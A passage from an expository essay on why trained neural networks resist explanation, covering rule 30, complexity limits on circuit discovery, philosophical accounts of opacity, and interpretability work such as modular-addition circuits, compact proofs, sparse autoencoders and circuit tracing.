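A contrast therefore determines which states can be merged. To find a level for a question about the future, one can group all states that give the same answer now, then split any group whose members lead to different groups later. For rule 146, grouping blocks of three cells by whether they are all 1s gives two groups that never need splitting. For rule 30, grouping pairs of cells by whether both are 1s also gives two groups, but 00 and 10 soon have to be separated. Rule 30 has no exact coarse-graining in pairs,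 so the splitting continues until all four arrangements are separate and the forecaster has to follow every cell.

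## Why a fully specified neural network can still be hard to explain

A trained neural network is as fully specified as rule 30. Anyone who has the file can read every number in it and repeat every step from input to output. Rule 30 is hard to predict because it applies its eight table entries over many steps. A neural network produces an output in far fewer stages, but it has millions or billions of numbers instead of eight table entries, and nobody chose them individually.

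### Weights, training and the forward pass

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers. It consists of units in layers, and each unit receives the outputs of the layer before. The unit multiplies each of them by a number called a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, its bias. In a common type of network, a unit whose total is negative then outputs 0. For layer i this gives

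$$h^{(i)}=\max\left(0,\;h^{(i-1)}W^{(i)}+b^{(i)}\right)$$

where h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of outputs of layer i, W⁽ⁱ⁾ holds its weights and b⁽ⁱ⁾ its biases. A forward pass is the calculation of every layer in turn, from the input to the final output.

A network that computes rule 30 is small enough to check by hand. Let L, C and R be the left, centre and right cells, and let [z] stand for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Four units are enough:

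$$u=2L+C+R,\qquad \text{output}=[u]-[u-1]-[u-2]+[u-3]$$

For the arrangement 100, u is 2, so the units give 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the output is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. For 110, u is 3 and the output is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. Both outputs match the rule's table, as do those for the other six arrangements.

These weights are easy to choose by hand, but nobody can choose the weights of a network that recognises photographs that way. Instead, a training program starts with random weights and runs the network on an example with a known answer. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would increase or reduce the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. After thousands or millions of these adjustments, the network usually gives good answers. The programmer writes the procedure and supplies the examples, but does not set any of the final weights.

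### Short code, long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Students learn to understand the code in an ordinary course. Anyone can compute any quantity inside the trained network, yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can explain how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations.

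The training code is a short description of the weights only for someone who also has the training examples and the random starting values. At 100 kilobytes each, the pictures in ImageNet come to about a trillion bits, so the code adds almost nothing to the total length. Someone who has all three still has to run the whole training process to get the weights.

Knowing the training code would not be enough to answer most questions about the trained network. If one laboratory trains a network on photographs of animals and another uses the same code on X-rays, the code cannot explain why the two networks differ, because both were trained with it. It also cannot explain why the first network calls a certain picture a dog rather than a cat, because the same code would have produced a network that gave the opposite answer if someone had swapped the dog and cat labels on the training pictures.

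The code does explain how to build such a network. Lillicrap and Kording consider this the more useful kind of understanding, because an engineer who knows the training procedure can change it to solve other problems, while someone who has only the weights can do little except repeat the original task. They recommend that neuroscientists focus on how brains develop and learn. This advice makes sense for people who want to build or modify learning systems, but a doctor who wants to know why the X-ray network found a tumour needs an explanation of the trained weights.

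Four separate obstacles make it hard to explain a fully specified neural network: the length of the explanation, the amount of computation, the lack of a suitable level of description, and the difficulty of searching for one.

### Length: some knowledge does not compress

Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing the board game Go well. People have long tried to condense good play into books, but any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter a great deal.

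Lillicrap and Kording argue that recognising objects is more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them must have stored them. People know about 30,000 kinds of object, and may store megabytes of information about them. In 2019, engineers could not readily shrink a network trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 1.6 million bits, somewhat less than the telephone directory. But people can find their way around the directory because it is in alphabetical order, while Lillicrap and Kording stress that nobody can make sense of the networks even after compression.

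A theorem seems to show that this length is unavoidable. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. If a predictor p can learn every sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most n bits, then

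$$K(p)>n-c$$

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p.

The proof uses the same trick as Gorard's machine that does the opposite of its own forecast. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs the digit it did not predict. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor of 1,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 1,000 bits, and a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself have about a million bits, even with unlimited computing time and data.

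The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity. It does not prove that a capable AI system must be complicated, though it is sometimes cited as proof of this. A short predictor can learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that endlessly repeats one block of a million coin flips.

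Legg also proves that one short program can learn every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. This covers any sequence that a real computer could generate for long. The program tries all programs of up to n bits, so after only 100 digits it may have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, which no computer could do. A fast predictor may well need to be long, like the table of 131,072 bits that the observer needed to predict rule 30 with a single look-up.

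Legg extends the theorem to measures of complexity that include computing time, since reversing one digit takes very little time. But a language model only has to predict the kinds of text that people write, and nobody knows how short a fast program for that could be. The many unconnected facts that trained networks can reproduce are better evidence that these networks need long descriptions.

### Computation: too long for a person, quick for a machine

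A forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A language model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations to produce one token, not counting some smaller computations. A person doing one operation per second without a break would take about 4,400 years. A chip that does 100 trillion operations per second would take 1.4 milliseconds.

No one can simulate such a network by hand, but anyone with the right computer can run it to find out what it will output. Computational irreducibility therefore does not prevent a single prediction. Irreducibility concerns how the work grows as a process runs for more steps, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. It could matter for a long text, because each token depends on the ones before it and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. However, 1,000 tokens take only about 1.4 seconds of arithmetic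 on the same chip.

Running the network shows its output for one input at a time. An input of 300 binary digits has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so nobody can learn what a network does in general by trying them all. The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist can tell that heating gas in a sealed container will raise its pressure, without calculating the new value. Nobody can predict in a comparable way how most of a large network's behaviour will change when the input changes.

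Irreducibility may be a greater problem for an AI agent that acts in the world over a long period. Some critics of research into the inner workings of networks argue that such an agent and its surroundings will be irreducible together, as they believe ecosystems are. If so, reading the agent's weights would not reveal exactly what it will do, and the only way to find out would be to run it in those surroundings. The argument rests on an analogy, since nobody has proved that ecosystems or AI agents are irreducible. It also applies only to exact forecasts. The critics accept that simplified models could make reliable predictions about an agent, though they expect these predictions to be limited in scope. Israeli and Goldenfeld found something similar in cellular automata, where a coarse question can be easy to answer even when the detailed one is not.

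### No known level with meaningful parts

In the small network for rule 30, every unit uses the same sum, 2L + C + R. The first unit outputs 2 for both 100 and 011, although these arrangements differ in every cell. None of the four units corresponds to a condition that a person would use to describe the rule, and only their combination gives the right answer. A single weight is even less informative, because doubling all the weights into the first unit and halving the weight on its output changes two of the network's layers but leaves its answers the same.

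A different network computes the same rule in a readable way:

$$n=[1-C-R],\qquad \text{output}=[1-L-n]+[L+n-1]$$

Here n is 1 only if the centre and right cells are both 0. The first term of the output is 1 if the left cell is 0 and at least one of the others is 1. The second is 1 if the left cell is 1 and the other two are 0. These are the only two ways to get a 1 under rule 30, so the network's parts amount to an explanation of the rule. The network also needs four units, one of which only passes the left cell's value to the second layer.

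The first network has only eight possible inputs, so a patient reader could work out that it computes the same function as the second. Nobody knows whether a large trained network has a readable equivalent, and nobody has a general method for finding one. In terms of David Marr's three levels, the engineers know every detail of the implementation and know what the network computes, at least as far as the training task defines it, but they don't know the algorithm, which is the level between those two.

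Lillicrap and Kording suggest testing a description at this middle level by whether an engineer could use it to write a powerful image recogniser directly, without training a network. In 2019, they knew of no description that passed this test.

The success of the gas law is a poor reason to expect a middle level of description for a neural network. The law can replace molecules with averages because the molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past. In a brain, each cell may be unique and may carry traces of experiences going back to birth. Much the same is true of a trained network, where each unit has its own weights and those weights depend on the whole course of training. Averaging is therefore unlikely to find the right parts, but a middle level may still exist. The parts of a computer program are not interchangeable either, and programmers describe it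 perfectly well by its functions.

A circuit is a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers looking for a circuit have to decide in advance what the smallest parts are, and usually assume that each performs exactly one operation. Different methods of analysis can then produce different circuits for the same behaviour. If someone analysed the first rule 30 network unit by unit and found no meaningful parts, the network might have none, or single units might be the wrong parts to examine.

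### Search: explanations that are hard to find

Even a short explanation may take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computation it takes to answer certain questions about a single output of a binary classifier.

Rule 30 can illustrate the questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It gives 0 for the arrangement 111. Only one cell must change to alter this result, since 011 gives 1. The smallest group of cells that settles the result, whatever the others are, has two cells. The left and centre cells are one such group, because 110 and 111 both give 0, while no single cell is enough. If only the left cell is fixed, at 1, one of the four ways of filling in the remaining cells gives a 1.

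Anyone can answer these questions from a table with eight rows, but a model with 300 binary inputs would need a table with 2³⁰⁰ rows. The results depend on the type of model:

| Question about one output | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters it? | fast | fast | hard |
| Does this group of inputs settle it? | fast | fast | hard |
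| What is the smallest group that settles it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| How many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | fast | hard | hard |

"Fast" means that the time needed to answer a question grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method is fast for every model unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists consider that very unlikely. The question marked "harder still" probably has no fast method even for someone who could instantly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

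Neural networks are the hardest to explain because they can imitate any logical circuit. For a given puzzle, someone could build a network that outputs 1 if its input is a correct solution and 0 otherwise. When an input produces 0, asking whether any change to it would alter the output is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast method of explaining every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

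The "hard" entries also differ in difficulty. A fast method can approximate the count in the last row for linear models, but probably not for networks. Barceló and colleagues also prove, under further technical assumptions, that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) covers similar questions about the parts of the network instead of the inputs. One is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output on its own. This is hard to determine for a single input, and harder if the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs. It stays hard for networks with few layers, and under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

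The more modest task of finding any circuit that gives the right output, together with one unit that the circuit cannot do without, turned out to be easy. If the complete network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, then switching off the units one at a time, in any order, must reach a point where switching off one more makes the output wrong. The units still on just before that point form a suitable circuit. A search can find such a point by repeated halving, as with the names in the telephone directory, so a network with a million units needs only about 20 tests.

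The circuit may still contain many useless units, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why automated searches often return circuits that are too large or that stop matching the network on new inputs. One well-known method goes through the parts one at a time and removes each one if doing so hardly changes the output. Because this method is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problem, but it suits the easy one.

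These results all concern worst cases. They rule out a method that is fast for every possible network, including networks built to encode puzzles. Trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues show that some of the hard questions about a single input can be converted into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. They doubt that trained networks are generally easy to analyse, because the methods tried so far have given mixed results, but those results are weak evidence about what other methods could do. Researchers are also still working on automated circuit searches with provable guarantees, the subject of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

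These results also do not measure how easily people can read a model. Decision trees are a common example of a readable model, yet it is hard to find the smallest group of inputs that settles a tree's answer. Someone who wants to know why a tree refused a loan can follow the path from the first question to the last, which gives a correct reason, though perhaps not the shortest. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition is the right one, and they note that the ranking of models depends on the questions chosen.

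### Philosophers on opacity

Philosophers call a system opaque if its user cannot grasp the steps or features that explain its output. Three of their accounts of opacity describe different obstacles to understanding.

Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations in the 2000s, called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the steps that matter to its result. If a person could never know them all, because of the kind of being they are, the process is essentially opaque to them. This definition fits the obstacle of computation, since nobody could go through 140 billion operations. But opacity in this sense is not enough to make a system hard to explain, because it also covers calculations that we understand very well. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit multiplications, more than anyone could keep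 track of, yet anyone who knows the method can explain the result.

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first two are corporate secrecy and the public's lack of training in reading code, neither of which is a problem for an expert who has the whole network. The third is a mismatch between how a training program arrives at its solution and how people reason. A person might recognise a handwritten digit by its loops and bars, but nothing in training makes a network divide the task into such steps. This is the problem of the missing level, and the length of what the network has learned makes it worse.

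Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguished three kinds of transparency: knowing the algorithm as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run on a particular machine. An engineer can have a complete record of a trained network's run and know exactly how the code performs the arithmetic, without knowing what algorithm the weights carry out. Creel's distinction helps explain the obstacle of search, because someone may have all the facts that determine the algorithm and still need a long computation to find it.

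Whether a system is opaque also depends on the question and the person asking it. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues advise neuroscientists who use networks as models of vision to specify what a model should explain, how much of it has to be intelligible, and to whom. People who work with networks every day will probably find them less mysterious than outsiders do, and scientists have often grown used to ideas that earlier generations found unintelligible. This is a good reason not to call networks opaque without qualification, but it does not help with a question that nobody can answer yet, such as what algorithm a particular large network uses to produce its next word.

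### The dispute over "inscrutable matrices"

Yudkowsky and others often call trained networks "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, such as the weights of one layer). Some of them conclude that AI developers should look for a design that is easier to read.

Defenders of neural networks reply that the networks are hard to explain mostly because of the task they perform. People can write about anything that exists and much that doesn't, so any system that predicts human text as well as a large language model must contain a vast amount of knowledge, whatever its design. They add that layers of matrix multiplication are among the easiest designs of this kind to understand. A network modelled more closely on the brain, with cells that fire at irregular times or weights stored in physical devices, would be much harder to study.

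They also object to the word "inscrutable", arguing that confusion is a fact about us and not about the thing that confuses us. An astronomer in 1600 could have called the planets' movements inscrutable after looking at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, but Johannes Kepler used the same tables to find simple laws.

Critics of this view point out that astronomers had to study the planets as they were, whereas engineers choose how to build an AI system. A program could play chess with a chess engine, do algebra with an algebra package and keep its facts in a list. If someone changed the entry for where penguins live, the program would use the new fact consistently in every answer and poem. Such a program would be very long but easy to search. People can easily use an encyclopedia that is far too long to remember, because they only need to find the right article. Even if Legg's theorem applied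 to language models, it would set a minimum for their length but would not determine how well they could be organised.

The two small networks for rule 30 support the critics on one point, that the task alone does not determine how readable a system is. Both perform the same task with the same number of units, but only one has parts with a plain meaning. The defenders still have a strong practical argument that a readable program matching a large language model may exist without anyone being able to write it. From the 1980s on, programmers tried to build intelligent systems out of explicit rules and definitions, but systems that learn large numbers of weights overtook theirs in translation, speech recognition and image recognition. The older approach might have succeeded with more time, but nobody has shown that it would have.

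Wolfram goes further than either side and doubts that trained networks have a readable mechanism at all. In a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he argues that training tries out pieces of irreducible computation until some combination happens to do the task, rather than assembling a solution from orderly parts. He compares this to building a wall from irregular stones by finding ones that fit. He illustrates the argument with small systems like cellular automata, in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. A program randomly changes which rules the cells follow and keeps the changes that don't make the result worse. The systems learn their tasks, but the patterns that solve them look haphazard, and Wolfram sees no way to explain them except by running them.

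These examples show that training can produce solutions without any obvious design. They are weaker evidence about large networks, whose training data contain much more structure that a solution could reflect. A system can also look irregular without being irreducible, as rule 90 does when it starts from a random row. Researchers have worked out readable mechanisms inside some small trained networks, so Wolfram's account cannot be true of every network. It could still be true of most of what a large network does, in which case explaining one behaviour would do little to help explain the next. In a more organised network, the parts researchers identified for one behaviour should turn up again in others.

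## How far learned models have been given shorter explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a trained neural network through its internal parts and what they compute. Its explanations are much shorter than a list of the network's weights. Some are exact, some are approximate, and some have an error that nobody has measured.

Rule 30 can be described in all three ways. "Each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, except that it copies the left neighbour when it and its right neighbour are both 0" is an exact description. Without the exception, the sentence is shorter and right for six of the eight arrangements, which makes it an approximate description with a known error. If someone came up with the shorter sentence after looking at a few cells and never counted the exceptions, it would be a readable story with an unknown error. The wording is the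 same in the last two cases, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone how far to trust it.

### A network that adds on a circle

An early success came from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The input is two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the right output is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. A table of the answers for all 113² = 12,769 possible pairs takes 12,769 × log₂ 113, or about 87,000 bits. The network's weights, about 226,000 of them, take 3.6 million bits at 16 bits each, so they are a much longer description of the answers than the table.

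The researchers used only 30 per cent of the pairs for training. The network soon memorised those, but it went on failing on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data. By then its weights had come to carry out a general method:

1. For each of five whole numbers k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), place a and b on a circle by computing the sine and cosine of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
2. Combine these with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, which gives the position of a + b on each circle.
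3. Give every possible answer c a score, and choose the answer with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

The α's are fixed positive numbers. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but a single value of k would leave very little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998, because 14 × 8/113 is almost one full turn. If all five cosines have a weight of 1, the right answer gets 5 and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

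The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the formula by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Replacing 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with simple trigonometric expressions did not change the network's accuracy.

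One can even show that the network makes no mistakes. The usual measure of error for a pair is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the network chooses wrongly, p is at most 1/2, so the error is at least 0.69. The average error over the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of training was 0.00000024, so the total is about 0.002, which is too small to include even one wrong choice. The network was also right on all the training pairs. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" is therefore an exact and very short description of its answers.

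The trigonometric method is longer than the one-line rule, because specifying five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes about 22 bits on top of the formula. But unlike the rule, we can use it to answer questions about the mechanism, such as what happens if someone removes frequency 14. The method only approximates the network's scores, since the formula gives the right answers with even more confidence than the network does.

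*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated this result and extended the method from addition modulo 113 to other group operations. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers solve modular addition with one of two algorithms. They called one "Clock", because it resembles how people read a clock, and the less familiar one "Pizza". So an explanation of one network can be false of another that gives the same answers.

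### Explanations scored by proofs

A good explanation of a network should reduce the work needed to establish what the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. For each explanation, they wrote a program that computes a number b from a network's weights, and proved that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. An explanation scores well if its program needs few operations and b is close to the true accuracy.

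The networks rely on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the input to another. Each number in the input gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40 and the others are much smaller, 41 gets about 77 per cent of the attention. The network copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares of attention, so it usually outputs the largest.

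Someone who knows nothing about this mechanism can still check the network by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 9, 50, 23, 4. If the network is right whenever the only numbers present are 50, 4 and 9, and also whenever they are 50, 4 and 23, then it must be right on this input too. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Even shorter proofs check only pairs, but they require nearly everything the researchers had learned about the mechanism.

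| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, taking account of parts that vary together | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, treating those parts separately | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because a proof must hold in the worst case for anything it leaves out. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 when some quantity is 1 and −10 when it is 0, while another part does the opposite. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can only guarantee that the sum is at least −20.

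Gross and colleagues also counted the values that each explanation leaves to be found by observation. Without any explanation, there are 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or about a billion values. The proof with combinations of three leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs generally left fewer values open but gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

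The method fails when small errors have no known pattern. If 100 parts each have an error of up to 0.01, in random directions, the errors typically add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof that doesn't use the directions has to allow for a total of 1. One of the short proofs approximates a part of the network that hardly affects the answer. It guarantees an accuracy of 63 per cent with a careful limit on the approximation error, but only 0.0003 per cent with a cruder limit, although the network's actual accuracy is the same.

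Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. A proof can't assume that they will cancel, because sometimes they don't. For example, the shortened description of rule 30, applied to random rows, is right for 75 per cent of cells after one step and 62.5 per cent after two.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by any other method. The test's great advantage is that nobody has to judge whether an explanation is readable. However, it needs a formal statement of what the network should do, which is easy to write for "pick the largest number" and very hard for "write a helpful answer". Gross and colleagues tried compact proofs only on single-layer networks, and they say the proofs led to no new kind of insight.

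### Dictionaries of features

For each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the list has 768 numbers. Most of them have no plain meaning on their own, probably because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition.

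A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and many of them turn out to correspond to something a person can name. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the dictionary as a code and ask how many bits it takes to send the activations to someone else. If each token uses L₀ features out of a dictionary of D, and B bits are enough to state the strength of each, then

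$$\text{bits per token}\approx L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

A published autoencoder for GPT-2 uses 65 features per token out of 25,000. Each feature takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it among the 25,000, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits, nearly four times as many.

The comparison favours the autoencoder in two ways. First, the autoencoder recovers only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations. Second, the 1,405 bits are only one part of a two-part code, because the receiver also needs the dictionary. The dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at the same precision. Since the code saves 3,971 bits per token, the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens, which is less text than a short novel.

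For other codes, leaving out the dictionary is a serious mistake. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is ever active. They calculate that this code needs 13,993 bits per token, but they reach that figure by multiplying the two terms in the brackets, which the formula adds. The correct value is about 2,006 bits, only 43 per cent more than for the real autoencoder. The code is impractical because its dictionary would have about 10⁶⁰² entries.

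The text itself is also a much shorter exact code for the activations, at most 15.6 bits per token, because someone who has GPT-2 can run it on the text and get them all. But the activations would be as unreadable as before. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations. Otherwise, the reader would have to consider how features interact, and 25,000 features form 312 million pairs.

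Description length is a better guide to a good dictionary than the number of active features, which researchers usually try to minimise. Suppose that properties A and B each occur in 10 per cent of tokens, independently. A dictionary with one feature for each property averages 0.2 active features and 0.938 bits per token. A dictionary with separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both" averages 0.19 active features and 0.954 bits. Counting active features therefore favours the second dictionary, which splits the properties unnecessarily, while description length favours the first. If A and B always occurred together, a single feature for "both" would be enough and would take half as many bits as separate features for A and B.

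In a test on handwritten digits, the shortest code used features that looked like pen strokes, the kind of part a person might use to describe a digit. Dictionaries with fewer active features came close to storing whole digits, and those with more broke the digits into fragments. But the test used one small dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

### Dividing up the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes what a network's activations are, but leaves open how its weights turn them into the next layer's activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide up the weights instead. They write the full list of weights θ* as a sum of components of the same size:

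$$\theta^*\approx\sum_{c}P_c$$

A training procedure adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input, and each is simple. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights is as simple as possible if every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Writing it down then takes only 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

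Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be scattered over several layers, but ideally they form one component. Deleting that component should change the output on inputs that require the fact and leave it unchanged on all others.

The components add up to the original weights, so in principle they leave hardly anything unexplained. The complete description may still be long, since a network that stores many facts will need many components. An explanation of how the network handles a single input can be shorter, because only a few components should matter for that input.

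Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that computes more functions than it has units. The method recovered the mechanisms with a small error. They acknowledge that it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. It also has to estimate which components matter for an input, because trying every combination would take far too long.

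### Tracing one answer through a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied a dictionary method to Anthropic's language models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the layers that process each token separately, using features that people can often interpret. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about a hundred active for each token.

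With these features in place of the original layers, the model chose the same next token as the original model for 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model had answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Leaving out the easy cases probably lowers the figure, and leaving out the original model's mistakes may raise it.

An attribution graph explains a particular answer by showing how the active features influence one another and the output. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for the word's first letter, which in turn promote "DAG".

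The features do not form an exact coarse-graining, because their later values also depend on details that the dictionary misses. The graph includes these details as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are not themselves explained. The graph gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. A better measure is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. In one example this share was 61 per cent, and a more generous score, which gives credit for partial explanations, was 80 per cent.

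A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less important parts. For another acronym, the score on the generous measure was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27. The published diagrams simplify further by grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues say the resulting accounts simplify even the limited understanding that the graphs provide. The method therefore produces an exact description with unexplained parts, a shorter approximate description with a score, and a readable account whose error is unknown.

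The researchers also changed individual features in the original model to see whether the effects matched the graphs. The strength of influence between two features in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier one. When they made the same change in the original model and in the version used to build the graph, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed considerably more after further layers. As with the compact proofs, small errors become a serious problem when they pass through many stages.

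The graphs also don't explain the model's attention. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt" last time. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs a few months later. This fills a large gap, although attention is often computed jointly by several parts of a layer, which makes it hard to describe simply.

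### Training networks to have short explanations

A developer can also train a network to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well enough when every unit outside it was frozen at its average activation. The threshold was a loss of 0.15, which in the usual units means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The search can't guarantee the smallest possible circuit, because finding it is computationally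 hard. The circuits it found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head (one of several parts of an attention layer that work side by side) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines the output.

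This circuit is about as readable as the small network for rule 30 whose parts are meaningful, and its error on the task is known. But the test is much more lenient than a compact proof, because it sets the rest of the network to average values rather than the worst possible ones. The circuit also explains only how the model chooses between two quotation marks, not how it produces the text between them.

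*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Zero weights need no explanation, so a large part of the whole network becomes readable in this sense. But a list of explained weights can still be very long, and explaining each weight does not by itself show how the weights work together.

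The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Another drawback is that a short explanation of a sparse model describes a different network from the one people use. To connect the two, the researchers trained sparse models together with translations between their activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, and they describe these results as preliminary.

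### Concepts that a model can report

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity is widely available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the two kinds of activity to a plan that someone can describe and the adjustments that keep them upright as they read.

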